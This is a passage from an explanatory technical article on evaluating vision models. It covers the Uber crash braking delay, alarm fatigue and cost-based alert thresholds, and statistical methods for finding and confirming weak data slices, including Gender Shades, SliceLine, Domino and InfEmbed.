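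With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It was designed to hold back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over first. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down towards her phone. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

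Braking at once would probably have reduced the impact speed but not prevented the collision. The car was travelling at 43 mph and covered about 22 metres in those last 1.2 seconds. By a rough calculation, full braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the impact speed would have been closer to 30 to 35 mph.

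The delay was one fault among several. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Still, the delay held back correct alarms along with false ones when there was least time to spare.

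After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about faster, busier roads. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the time of impact and stopped the car in time. Fixing the perception errors achieved far more than removing the delay alone could have.

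### Alarm fatigue and cheap review

People who receive too many alerts may respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call alarm fatigue. Police in the US city of Oakland receive alerts from 293 number-plate cameras made by Flock Safety. The Hungarian news site Origo reports that the cameras sent 1,099,837 alerts in 2025, about 3,000 a day, and that officers ignore them. More than 620,000 of the alerts were about stolen cars or plates, in a year with about 3,000 such thefts. That is roughly 200 alerts per theft, although Origo puts the ratio at 70.

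Many of those alerts may have been correct. Every camera that a stolen car passes sends a new alert, so one car can set off dozens. The figures measure the officers' workload, not the cameras' error rate. Grouping the alerts for each car would reduce the workload without changing the vision model.

Some developers and users accept a large number of false positives on purpose. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The county's superintendent at the time made a similar argument to CBS News, that the program's job was to raise an alert and people's job was to verify it. (The company has also advertised its system's ability to tell guns from phones and hand tools, as The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes.)

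The argument is reasonable where review is quick and a mistake does little harm. Baltimore City's schools, which are separate from the county's, use scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools. The scanners are not camera-based detectors, but the schools face the same choice. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, nearly always for something like a laptop or a drink can. That is about 155 alerts per school. If checking a bag takes 20 seconds, staff at each school spend about 52 minutes in total on these alerts every morning.

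The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a BB gun in the next. School leaders believe the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, which would be hard to measure. A guard who has opened thousands of harmless bags may look less carefully into the next one. A high rate of false alarms also doesn't guarantee that a system will detect real threats. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the same company's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several schools while flagging laptops and water bottles.

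Omnilert's system also failed to detect the handgun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, and a survivor is now suing the company. Omnilert says the gun was not visible to the cameras, in which case no detection threshold would have helped.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a scene contains a gun with probability *p*. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. If it raises an alert, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm, leaving aside the cost of handling a real gun. Raising the alert is the cheaper choice when

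$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a false alarm costs $1 and a missed gun costs $10 million, the system should raise an alert whenever the chance of a gun is above about 1 in 10 million. If a false alarm costs $1,000, the system should raise an alert only when the chance is above 1 in 10,000.

The same invented costs can be applied to the three thresholds from the earlier table. The totals are for 1,000 days.

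| Threshold | False alarms | Expected misses | Total at $1 per false alarm | Total at $1,000 per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100,000 | 0.03 | $0.4 million | $100.3 million |
| Middle | 10,000 | 0.10 | $1.0 million | $11.0 million |
| High | 1,000 | 0.30 | $3.0 million | $4.0 million |

The low threshold is best if a false alarm takes a reviewer a minute to check, and the high threshold is best if police are sent out for every false alarm. The middle threshold is best when a false alarm costs between about $8 and $222.

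The cost of a false alarm has to include the harm done when review fails. Putting a price on harm such as a child being held at gunpoint is uncomfortable, but leaving it out counts it as zero. Suppose that one false alarm in 1,000 gets past the reviewers and leads to an armed response, as at Kenwood, causing $100,000 of harm. That adds an average of $100 to the cost of each false alarm, which makes the middle threshold the cheapest even though each review still costs only $1.

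Alarm fatigue can also change which threshold is best. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of real guns when they get ten alerts a day but only 80% when they get a hundred. The middle threshold then catches 86% of guns (0.90 × 0.95) and the low one 78% (0.97 × 0.80), so the low threshold misses more guns as well as producing more false alarms.

A developer can use different thresholds for different responses. A security system can send an image to a reviewer at a low threshold and call the police only at a much higher one or after the reviewer confirms the detection. A car can slow down gently for a possible obstacle and brake hard only for a probable one.

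An engineer should check a detector's confidence score before using it as *p*. If the students are right that the Kenwood alert was rated 90%, that rating could have meant a 90% chance of a gun only if such alerts are usually real, but fewer than 1% of the county's alerts required a call to the police. The usual check is to count how many past alerts with similar scores were correct. Guns in schools are so rare that this count will nearly always be zero, so the engineer has to measure recall on staged scenes and the false-alarm rate on ordinary footage, then combine them with an estimate of how often real guns appear.

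## How is a model tested on slices named in advance, and how many images does that take?

Engineers can also look for weak slices before they have seen any mispredictions. They start by listing the conditions the model has to handle. For a pedestrian detector, the list might include darkness, rain, distance and whether a parked car hides part of the person. The conditions should come from the system's intended use, which for a self-driving car means its operational design domain. They then label every test image with these properties, compute the score for each slice and compare it with a limit.

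The tester should set the limit before seeing any results. Suppose a detector may miss at most 5% of pedestrians in any slice, and it then misses 7% at dusk. If the limit had not been written down beforehand, the tester could easily argue that 7% is good enough for dusk, or that dusk images belong with the daytime ones.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, used named slices to test three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. They first labelled the people in two existing test sets by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one set, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or only 22 people.

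They therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and the countries together span a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the team counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades of skin.

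The highest error rate of any program was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, or about 94 errors among 271 women and 3 among 385 men.

The make-up of a test set can hide a gap like this. Suppose a program misclassifies 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. Its overall error rate would be 8.0% on the new set but 2.3% on IJB-A. Scoring all women as one group would also hide much of the gap, because their error rate on the new set would be 17%.

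The portraits were posed and evenly lit, so error rates on everyday photographs could differ. Skin type was also strongly correlated with country. About 97% of the European politicians had lighter skin, so differences between the parliaments' photographs could explain part of the gap. South Africa was the only country with large numbers of both lighter- and darker-skinned members, so its photographs are the best place to check whether the gap remains within one country.

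### How combinations use up the images

The slice "darker-skinned women" combines two properties, skin tone and gender. Combining more properties quickly leaves too few images in each slice. Six properties with four values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 slices, so a test set of 100,000 images has an average of about 24 images per slice.

Real images are not spread evenly across conditions, and the dangerous conditions are often uncommon. The last column of this table covers the case where each value in the combination occurs in 5% of the images, independently of the others.

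| Properties combined | Number of slices | Images per slice, if evenly spread | Images per slice, if each value is uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 240 | 6,250 | 250 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 1,563 | about 12 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 24 | almost certainly none |

A tester can collect more images of children in dark clothing on snowy evenings, but can do this for only a few such combinations, so someone has to decide which ones matter.

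### Searching the combinations

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, wrote a program called Slice Finder that searches for weak combinations. It works on a table with one row per example and one column per property. For each slice *S*, it calculates an effect size, which is the gap in average loss between the slice and all the other examples *S′*, measured in standard deviations:

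$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\bar\psi_S - \bar\psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here ψ̄ is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the losses. The program also runs Welch's t-test, which measures how far the gap exceeds what chance would normally produce:

$$t = \frac{\bar\psi_S - \bar\psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2/|S| + \sigma_{S'}^2/|S'|}}$$

In the earlier street example, the model got 40% of 300 rainy-night images wrong and 3% of 9,700 daytime images. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the effect size is 1.0, which statisticians usually call large, and *t* is 13, far more than chance could explain. With only ten rainy-night images and the same error rates, the effect size would still be 1.0, but *t* would be 2.4.

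The search moves from broad slices to narrow ones:

1. List every slice that has one property, such as "night" or "rain".
2. Keep those whose effect size reaches a threshold chosen by the user.
3. Test these for statistical significance, largest first, and report the ones that pass.
4. Add one more property to each slice that was not reported, leave out any combination that lies inside a reported slice, and go back to step 2.

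Slice Finder stops when it has found as many slices as the user asked for or has no combinations left to try. Chung and colleagues tested it on census records of 30,000 people, with a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The weak slices included 14,065 married people and a group of 94 people who all reported the same capital gain. The team also planted weak slices by flipping labels at random, to measure how well the search worked. Slice Finder recovered these much better than an algorithm that clustered similar examples.

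If "night" passes both tests, Slice Finder reports it and does not test "night and rain". Chung and colleagues chose this rule because the broader slice is larger and easier to understand. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) object in *SliceLine* that the rule can hide the slices with the largest errors. This is a serious drawback for safety testing because a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians at night might miss half of them on rainy nights. An engineer who is told only about "night" may add thousands of dry night images without fixing the worst problem.

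SliceLine instead gives every slice a score that balances its error rate against its size:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

Here ē_S is the error rate in the slice, ē is the overall error rate, *n* is the number of examples in the whole set, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A slice needs a score above zero to be reported. Because the rainy-night slice contains only 3% of the images, its score falls from 6.7 with α at 0.95 to −11.8 with α at 0.5, and it is no longer reported.

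SliceLine saves time by skipping combinations of properties that cannot qualify. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 examples. Adding a property can't make a slice larger, so if only 800 of 100,000 images show snow, the program skips every combination that includes snow because none can reach the minimum of 1,000. A narrow slice also cannot have more errors than the broader slices that include it, so the program can calculate the highest score a combination could reach and skip it if that score is too low. Within these limits, SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, while Slice Finder is not.

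The default minimum excludes every pair of uncommon conditions in the table above. *AutoSlicer* (2022) and *HiBug2* (2025) describe later search programs that also skip slices below a minimum size. A tester can lower the minimum, but if the average error rate is 4%, more than a third of 32-image slices with that same true rate would show an error rate over 6% by chance.

### Getting the labels from another model

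Both programs need a table of each image's properties, and most image collections don't have one. Labelling six properties in 100,000 images requires 600,000 labels, which takes more than 800 hours at five seconds each. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP for most of the labelling and then searched the table with a version of SliceLine.

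They tested three models on pedestrians from two sets of street images, BDD100k and Cityscapes, and one set of railway images, RailSem19. They cut each pedestrian out of the image and dropped the smallest ones, which neither CLIP nor a person could label reliably. CLIP labeled each remaining pedestrian as young or adult, male or female, having dark or white skin, wearing dark or bright clothing, and blurry or sharp. Some labels came with the data, such as whether a pedestrian in BDD100k was partly hidden. The search combined at most two properties. For the street models, it reported slices with at least 1.5 times the average error rate.

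CLIP's labels contain many mistakes, so the team checked 60 examples of each value by hand. CLIP was right about 99% of the pedestrians it called adults in Cityscapes, but only 42% of those it called young in RailSem19.

Wrong labels usually make a weak slice look better than it is. In an invented example, CLIP labels some pedestrians as carrying an umbrella, and 60% of them really are. Of the pedestrians it labels as having no umbrella, 95% have none. A detector misses 20% of the "umbrella" group and 4% of the others. The true error rate for people with umbrellas must be higher than 20%, because the group also contains people without umbrellas, who are easier to detect. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate it with

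$$e_{\text{true}} = \frac{e_1\,p_2 - e_2\,(1-p_1)}{p_1 + p_2 - 1}$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the observed error rates of pedestrians with and without the label, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of those two groups that CLIP labelled correctly. The example gives (0.20 × 0.95 − 0.04 × 0.40) / 0.55, or about 32%.

The formula assumes that the detector's misses are independent of CLIP's mistakes, which the team found is not always true. Their full equation has extra terms for this dependence, but estimating them would take a lot of labelling by hand, so the program leaves them out. The formula also becomes unreliable when *p*₁ + *p*₂ is close to 1, because the labels then give almost no information about the property, so the program discards such slices.

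The team checked the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities that already had human labels. The model under test had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it failed on 5.6% of them. It often failed when the person wore a hat, apparently because it classified the hat instead. The error rate for women in hats was 69% based on the human labels. The estimate from CLIP's raw labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The six slices that ranked highest with human labels were all among the top seven after correction.

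The correction can also overestimate error rates. In simulations with poor labels, the corrected error rates were either close to the true rates or too high, while the uncorrected rates were much too low for weak slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating errors is the safer mistake. That is reasonable for choosing what to investigate next, but an engineer with a limited budget may spend it on a slice that was never weak.

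The table shows some of the weak slices found in the pedestrian data. An error here is a real pedestrian whom the model missed or outlined too poorly to count as a detection.

| Data | Average error rate | Weak slice | Pedestrians in slice | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 5.7% | Sharp image, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 690 | 10.5% |
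| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young | 541 | 86.6% |
| RailSem19 | 64.4% | Young, dark skin | 173 | 100% |

The BDD100k result is doubtful. The top five slices for that model all consisted of pedestrians in sharp images, which is odd, since blur normally makes detection harder. In the hand check, only 48% of the pedestrians labelled "sharp" were sharp, and 71% of those labelled "blurry" were blurry. The denominator is therefore 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and dividing by it makes any error in the numerator about five times larger. With only 60 examples per value, the 0.19 could easily be 0.10 or 0.28.

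The labels in Cityscapes were better. The denominator for skin colour is 0.50, and all five top slices included dark skin. Even so, 45% of the pedestrians whom CLIP labelled as dark-skinned were not dark-skinned. Some may have been standing in shadow, which could cause errors in both CLIP and the tested model, and the correction does not account for this kind of connection between their errors. The result justifies labelling more pedestrians by hand, but the 10.5% is not yet a reliable error rate.

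The 100% error rate for the RailSem19 slice seems to be a capped value. The team reports that the slice was 46 points worse than the average of 64.4%, which would make its error rate about 110%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the correction clearly overshot, though the slice may still be weak.

The method only covers missed pedestrians, because a list of properties for false positives would have to describe everything else in the scene.

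### How many images a slice needs

Even with perfect labels, a small slice gives only a rough error rate. If a model makes 12 errors on 40 images, its measured error rate is 30%, but another 40 images of the same kind might produce 8 errors or 16. A confidence interval shows the range of true error rates that fit the result. Wilson's formula works well for small samples. For a measured error rate *p̂* on *n* images, the 95% interval is

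$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 12 errors in 40 images, the interval for the error rate is about 18% to 45%. Halving its width takes about four times as many images.

| Images | Errors | Measured error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
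| 400 | 120 | 30% | 26% to 35% |
| 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% | 29% to 31% |

If the model makes one error on a 24-image slice from the six-property example, the interval for its error rate on that slice is 0.7% to 20%, so the slice could be among the model's best or its worst.

A few hundred images can be enough to reveal a very large gap between slices. In Gender Shades, the confidence interval for the error rate is about 29% to 41% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% to 2.3% for lighter-skinned men, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

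Anyone who sets a limit in advance also has to decide how to treat this uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 5% and the model misses 12 of 300 pedestrians at dusk, or 4%. The interval is 2.3% to 6.9%, so the true rate may well be over the limit. Under a strict rule, the slice passes only if the whole interval is below 5%, which takes about 1,800 images at a measured rate of 4%. Under a lenient rule, the slice fails only if the whole interval is above 5%, so a slice with few images would nearly always pass. The strict rule is better for safety because the lenient one rewards a developer for collecting less data.

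When a test produces no errors, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. No errors in 300 images shows only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 images with no errors, or about 4,700 with one error.

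These numbers hold only if the images are independent, and frames from one camera are not. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames cover only 100 seconds and may show the same three pedestrians. It is safer to count separate pedestrians or journeys than frames.

### Testing many slices at once

When a model does no worse on a slice than elsewhere, a significance test at the 5% level still flags that slice as weak about one time in twenty. If a tester checks 200 such slices, the test will wrongly flag about ten. Chung and colleagues point out that even eight tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false finding.

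The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each result comes with a p-value, the probability that a slice with no real weakness would look at least this bad by chance. With 200 slices, the tester accepts a finding only if its p-value is at most 0.00025. This makes false findings rare, but it also makes the tester miss more real weaknesses, especially in small slices.

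False-discovery control is less strict because it allows some false findings and limits only their expected share of all findings. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its position in the list times 0.05/200. The tester then finds the last p-value within its limit and counts it and all those before it as findings.

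| Position | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00050 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00075 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.00090 | 0.00100 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.00400 | 0.00125 | No |

If every later p-value is also over its limit, the tester reports four weak slices, instead of only the top two as with the Bonferroni correction. On average, at most 5% of the slices reported this way will not actually be weak, provided the tests are independent or related only in certain ways. Slices such as "night" and "night and rain" share images, so their tests are not independent.

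Both methods require the number of tests in advance, which an interactive search like Slice Finder cannot provide. Chung and colleagues instead use alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for false findings, uses part or all of it on each test, and regains some whenever a test produces a finding. They test the largest slices first because those are more likely to produce findings early. On the census data, alpha-investing was slightly more accurate than the other two methods.

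Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false findings unlikely in SliceLine because it reports few slices, requires them to be large, and leaves people to inspect the results. This reasoning holds for slices of 1,000 images but not for slices near the minimum of 32. With an average error rate of 4%, a 1,000-image slice with no real weakness would reach 6% by chance only about once in a thousand times.

Missing a weak slice can lead to someone's death, whereas a false finding usually wastes some of an engineer's time. It therefore makes sense to search with a loose threshold and then check the results strictly on new data.

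### Why a weak slice needs fresh images

A slice found by searching for high error rates will usually look worse than it is. If a model has a true error rate of 10% on each of 200 slices of 40 images, the average slice will show four errors. The worst will typically show about ten, or 25%, by chance alone. If the tester collects 40 new images for that slice, the expected number of errors is four again.

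The same exaggeration affects slices that really are weak, though less so when they are large. A Wilson interval does not correct for it, because the formula assumes that the tester chose the slice before seeing the errors. For ten errors in 40 images, the interval is about 14% to 40%, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

When confirming a weak slice, the tester should therefore not count the images that led to its discovery. Whoever picks the new images should not know which of them the model gets wrong. If new images are hard to get, the tester can split the test set at the start, search one half for weak slices and keep the other for confirmation, although each slice then has only half as many images.

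The same problem affects repairs. If an engineer retrains a model because of the unlucky slice above and then tests it on fresh images, the error rate will probably fall from 25% to about 10% even if the retraining did nothing. The engineer therefore needs to test the old model on the same fresh images for comparison.

### What named slices miss

The main objection to this approach is that it finds only weaknesses somebody thought of. For example, few people listing test conditions for a gun detector would have included a hand near the hip holding a bag of crisps. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) write that "anticipating all critical slices is impractical" and that labels miss complicated scenes, such as a car hidden by a tree. Chung and colleagues make a similar point about engineers who have already explored their data at length.

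Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that their method depends on a complete list of properties and on a test set that covers them. They also searched the celebrity photographs with three methods that need no list. The top slice from each overlapped only slightly with the worst named slices. These methods may have found weaknesses that the list left out, but the team could not work out what the images in each slice had in common.

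Unlike automatic discovery, naming slices in advance lets a regulator or buyer set requirements for them before a detector is built. They can demand, for example, that it miss no more than 5% of pedestrians at night, and hold every supplier to the same test. A fixed list also makes the statistics easier, because the tester knows the number of tests beforehand and has not picked any slice because the model scored badly on it by chance. Testing named slices can also show where a model works well, while a search for weak slices returns only the failures.

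The list can also grow as people examine a model's errors. After a radiologist noticed the missing drains among the false negatives, anyone could label cases of "collapsed lung without a drain" and test the next model on that slice.

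## How can an algorithm find weak slices that nobody named?

A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains by looking through a classifier's errors. Slice discovery methods try to automate that step. Most use embeddings to find groups of similar images on which a model does badly, so nobody has to guess the relevant property beforehand or label the images with it.

### The slice discovery problem

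Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem formally. The algorithm receives a trained classifier and a set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on. It must return groups of images on which the classifier does badly. Each group must also be coherent, meaning that its images share a property an expert would recognise.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A group of all the errors meets the first, and a group of sunny motorway images meets the second. Ordinary clustering groups similar images whether or not the model fails on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each image's loss to its embedding as one more number before clustering often fails to fix this, probably because one number has little effect among hundreds of others.

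To score a slice discovery method, researchers need a model whose weak slices they already know. The usual score is precision-at-10. The method ranks the images in each group by how strongly they belong to it, and the score is the fraction of the top ten that belong to the true slice. If the true slice is "night" and eight of the ten images show night scenes, the score is 0.8. When the method returns several groups, researchers use the score of the group that best matches the true slice.

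A method can get full marks for ten correct images even if the slice contains a thousand. The score also doesn't penalize it for returning other, meaningless groups. Counting only the best match raises the scores of bad methods, which can reach 0.2 by chance. If a slice makes up 10% of the images, ten images picked at random will contain one member on average, but the best of five random groups will contain about two.

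### How Domino works

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, first embeds every image with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text. It then fits a mixture model, which describes the test set as a mixture of groups. Each group has a size, a typical position and spread in the embedding space, and its own frequencies of labels and predictions.

For an image with embedding *z*, label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the weight of group *j* is

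$$w_j = P(j)\; P(z \mid j)\; \big[P(y \mid j)\, P(\hat y \mid j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Dividing group *j*'s weight by the total weight over all groups gives the probability that the image belongs to group *j*. Domino calculates these probabilities for every image, uses them to update the description of each group, and repeats both steps until the result barely changes.

The number γ controls how much the labels and predictions matter compared with the embedding. Suppose a bird classifier often reports a bird in photographs of empty sky. Domino has to place one of these false positives in one of two groups.

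| Group | Share labelled "no bird" | Share predicted "bird" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error slice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Normal slice | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

If the groups are equally large and the embedding fits both equally well, the error slice has a probability of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.0475), or 94%, when γ is 1. When γ is 0, the labels and predictions have no effect, so the probability is 50%.

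Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. A high value helps because the embedding contains many numbers, and a slice's fit to the whole embedding is the product of its fits to each number. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, so if the normal slice fits each one just 10% better than the error slice does, it fits the whole embedding about 200,000 times better. With γ at 1, the error slice's advantage of 17 to 1 on label and prediction is too small to outweigh this. With γ at 10, that advantage grows to about 2 trillion to 1, and the image joins the error slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the groups look incoherent and to raise it when the groups contain too few errors.

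Domino fits 25 groups and returns the ones whose labels and predictions differ most. To describe a group, it averages the embeddings of the group's images and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks, from a long list of phrases, the one whose text embedding has the highest dot product with that difference.

The subtraction matters because the group's average mostly reflects the class. In an embedding with only two numbers, one for how much an image looks like a car and one for how dark it is, a group of cars at night might average (0.9, 0.5) and all cars (0.9, 0.1). The phrase "a photo of a car", at (1, 0), has a dot product of 0.90 with the group's average, higher than the 0.67 for "a photo of night", at (0.2, 0.98). Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.4), which has a dot product of 0 with the car phrase and 0.39 with the night phrase.

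Domino can only offer descriptions from the list. For ImageNet, the team made one phrase from each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, it used about 160,000 passages from doctors' reports.

### How often Domino finds the slice

The team tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers with known weak slices. The team created the slices by changing the training data to imitate the three usual causes of weak slices.

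| Cause | Change to the training data | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare images | One subgroup makes up only 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |
| Spurious correlation | The label has a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with another property | 706 |
| Bad labels | 1% to 30% of the labels in one subgroup are wrong | 327 |

Most of the classifiers worked on everyday photographs or celebrity portraits, 221 on chest X-rays, and 30 on recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, while no earlier method found more than 23%. On the photographs and portraits, Domino's top description was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause. The right name was among its top ten descriptions about half the time.

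Domino therefore missed nearly two-thirds of the slices, although each one lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Counting some of these as misses may be unfair, because a trained classifier can have real weaknesses besides the planted one, and Domino got no credit for finding them. The evaluation also included simulated classifiers whose other errors fell at random, and scores on these were often higher.

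With trained classifiers and everyday images, using the classifier's own internal activations as the embedding instead of CLIP lowered the average precision-at-10 by nearly 15 points. BiT, an embedding that uses no text, did as well as CLIP. The joint image-text embedding therefore didn't explain the better groups in this test, though it is still necessary for the descriptions.

A much simpler baseline, which treats each cell of the confusion matrix as a group, beat Domino's mixture model on slices caused by spurious correlation in everyday images. Correlation slices make up more than half of the benchmark. If a classifier relies on sky to detect birds, most of its false positives will be skies without birds, so the false-positive cell is already close to the weak slice. An engineer would still have to work out what the images have in common. On the other two kinds of slice in everyday images,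 Domino's mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next best method.

Results since then depend heavily on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues compare methods on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the weak slices are the two mismatched combinations. Domino scores a perfect 1.00. On NICO++, a set of photographs of various objects in various contexts, it scores only 0.24 to 0.27, depending on how strongly object and context correlate.

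Even the perfect score on Waterbirds may be too high, because mismatched birds are no rarer than the others in the official validation and test data. Konforti and colleagues resampled the validation data to match the training data, which left only 199 mismatched birds among 3,696 images. Domino then scored 0.53 on an ordinary classifier. Their version is closer to what an engineer faces, because weak slices are often rare.

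### What other methods group on

GEORGE and Spotlight, two methods older than Domino, search the classifier's own embedding. GEORGE compresses the embedding and clusters the images of each class separately, without using the errors. Spotlight looks for a round region of the embedding with the highest average loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues required each region to cover at least 2% of the images, which stops Spotlight from selecting only a few images with very high loss. Because Spotlight uses only the loss, it cannot tell a confident false positive from a confident false negative, so one region can mix the two. Domino keeps them apart by modelling labels and predictions separately.

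*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), by Jain and colleagues, helps explain why a classifier's own embedding works badly. Their method trains a second, linear classifier in an embedding to separate the images that the original classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The direction from right to wrong is called a "failure direction", and the images furthest along it are the most typical failures. With the original classifier's own embedding, the result closely followed that classifier's confidence, which an engineer already has. The original classifier also fitted its training images perfectly, so the method marked all of them as correct, even those from the weak group. CLIP's embedding worked best, and an older image-only embedding was only slightly worse.

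A single direction ranks images from typical successes to typical failures. If a bird classifier fails on images of birds on water and on images taken at sunset, the two groups may end up mixed at the failure end of the ranking. This could be why failure directions score only 0.19 on NICO++ in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

*FACTS* (2023) relies on the idea that stronger shortcuts are easier to detect. It first amplifies the correlations the model has learned, so that images that break them stand out more, and then divides the images into slices. In one example, most birds in the training data appeared on grass, and FACTS returned "bird in water" and "bird at sunset" as weak slices. It also returned birds on grass, but the model was right about all of them, so an engineer could discard that slice at once. FACTS scores 0.56 to 0.62 on NICO++, more than twice as high as Domino. It was designed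 for failures caused by correlations and offers no obvious help with slices that are weak because annotators labelled them badly.

Two images can look alike and still fail for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define a coherent slice as one whose errors have the same cause in the training data. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if the developer removed one training image and retrained the model. This quantity is the influence of the training image on the test image:

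$$I(z', z) = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *z′* is the training image and *z* is the test image. Each gradient ∇*L* shows how that image's loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A full list of influences on a test image would have one number for every training image. InfEmbed shortens this list to about 100 numbers and clusters the test images that have similar lists.

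The mathematics groups errors of the same type without a setting like γ. If InfEmbed uses only the model's last layer, the similarity of two test images is

$$(y - p)^{\top}(y' - p') \times x^{\top}x'$$

where *y* is the label, *p* the predicted probabilities and *x* the image's representation in the last layer. Take two false positives, each an image with no bird that the model called "bird" with 90% confidence. For each, *y* − *p* is (−0.9, 0.9), and the first factor is 1.62. Between one of them and a missed bird with the same confidence, it is −1.62. Between one of them and an image that the model correctly called "no bird" with 90% confidence, it is 0.18. If all the images look about equally similar, the false positives end up together and the missed birds elsewhere.

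InfEmbed beat Domino on Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark in eight of the nine combinations of data type and cause. The largest gain was on rare slices in everyday images, where precision-at-10 rose from 0.40 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed's slices are more coherent, but this is weaker evidence because they measure coherence with the quantity that InfEmbed minimises.

InfEmbed can also identify the training images that most hurt a model's performance on a slice. In one experiment, researchers added an artificial mark to every training X-ray of one age group but left the test images unmarked. The model then failed on that age group in the test set. InfEmbed found the failures, and about 80% of the training images it identified as most harmful had the mark. An engineer looking at those images would have a good chance of spotting it.

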